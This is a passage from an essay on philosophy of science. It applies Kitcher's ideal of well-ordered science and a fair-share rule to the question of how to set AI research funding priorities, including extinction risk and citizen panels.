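In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) propose a "fair-share" rule for medicine, under which each disease would get a share of the world's research resources in proportion to the suffering it causes. A similar rule for AI would direct money towards harms in poor countries that rich countries' voters might ignore. But if it counted only suffering that has already happened, it would give nothing to preventing human extinction. To cover extinction, the rule would have to count expected harm, which again depends on disputed probabilities.

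Future people can't attend meetings, and although Kitcher's citizens are supposed to consider them, as they consider outsiders, he doesn't say how much weight they should get. A panel that counted everyone who might ever live could spend its whole budget on research into extinction risks, while one that considered only its members' grandchildren might not. Citizens have as much right as longtermists to decide how much future people should count when citizens' taxes fund the research, though neither group can claim to know what future people would say.

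### Can an imaginary meeting guide anyone?

Keren's main objection is that the usual arguments for democracy don't support an imaginary vote. Taking part in elections may make people better citizens, but only if the elections are real. Real votes may also produce good decisions, and an ideal vote would produce even better ones, but we aren't good at predicting what an ideal vote would decide. If we were, we could govern countries by those predictions instead of holding elections.

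A funder deciding whether to give interpretability 20 or 30 percent of a budget would have serious trouble settling the question by imagining what well-informed citizens would want, because two funders who disagree could each imagine citizens who agree with them.

The ideal is more useful for spotting clear failures. When Kitcher wrote, scientists defended genome research partly as a way to spare children from terrible diseases. But about a million American children were living in homes with toxic levels of lead, and no programme existed to remove it. The same concern for children would support removing the lead, and we can see that without simulating a national debate. Similarly, a company that studies cyberattacks because they could cut patients off from hospital care should be equally willing to study whether its own software does the same.

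For closer decisions, Keren's objection is a good reason to ask real people. A foundation could give a randomly selected panel control over the weights for a tenth of its budget and publish how the resulting projects differed from the ones its staff would have chosen. It should also invite people harmed by AI to propose outcomes before the panel votes, because a random sample of the public will usually miss the rarest harms.
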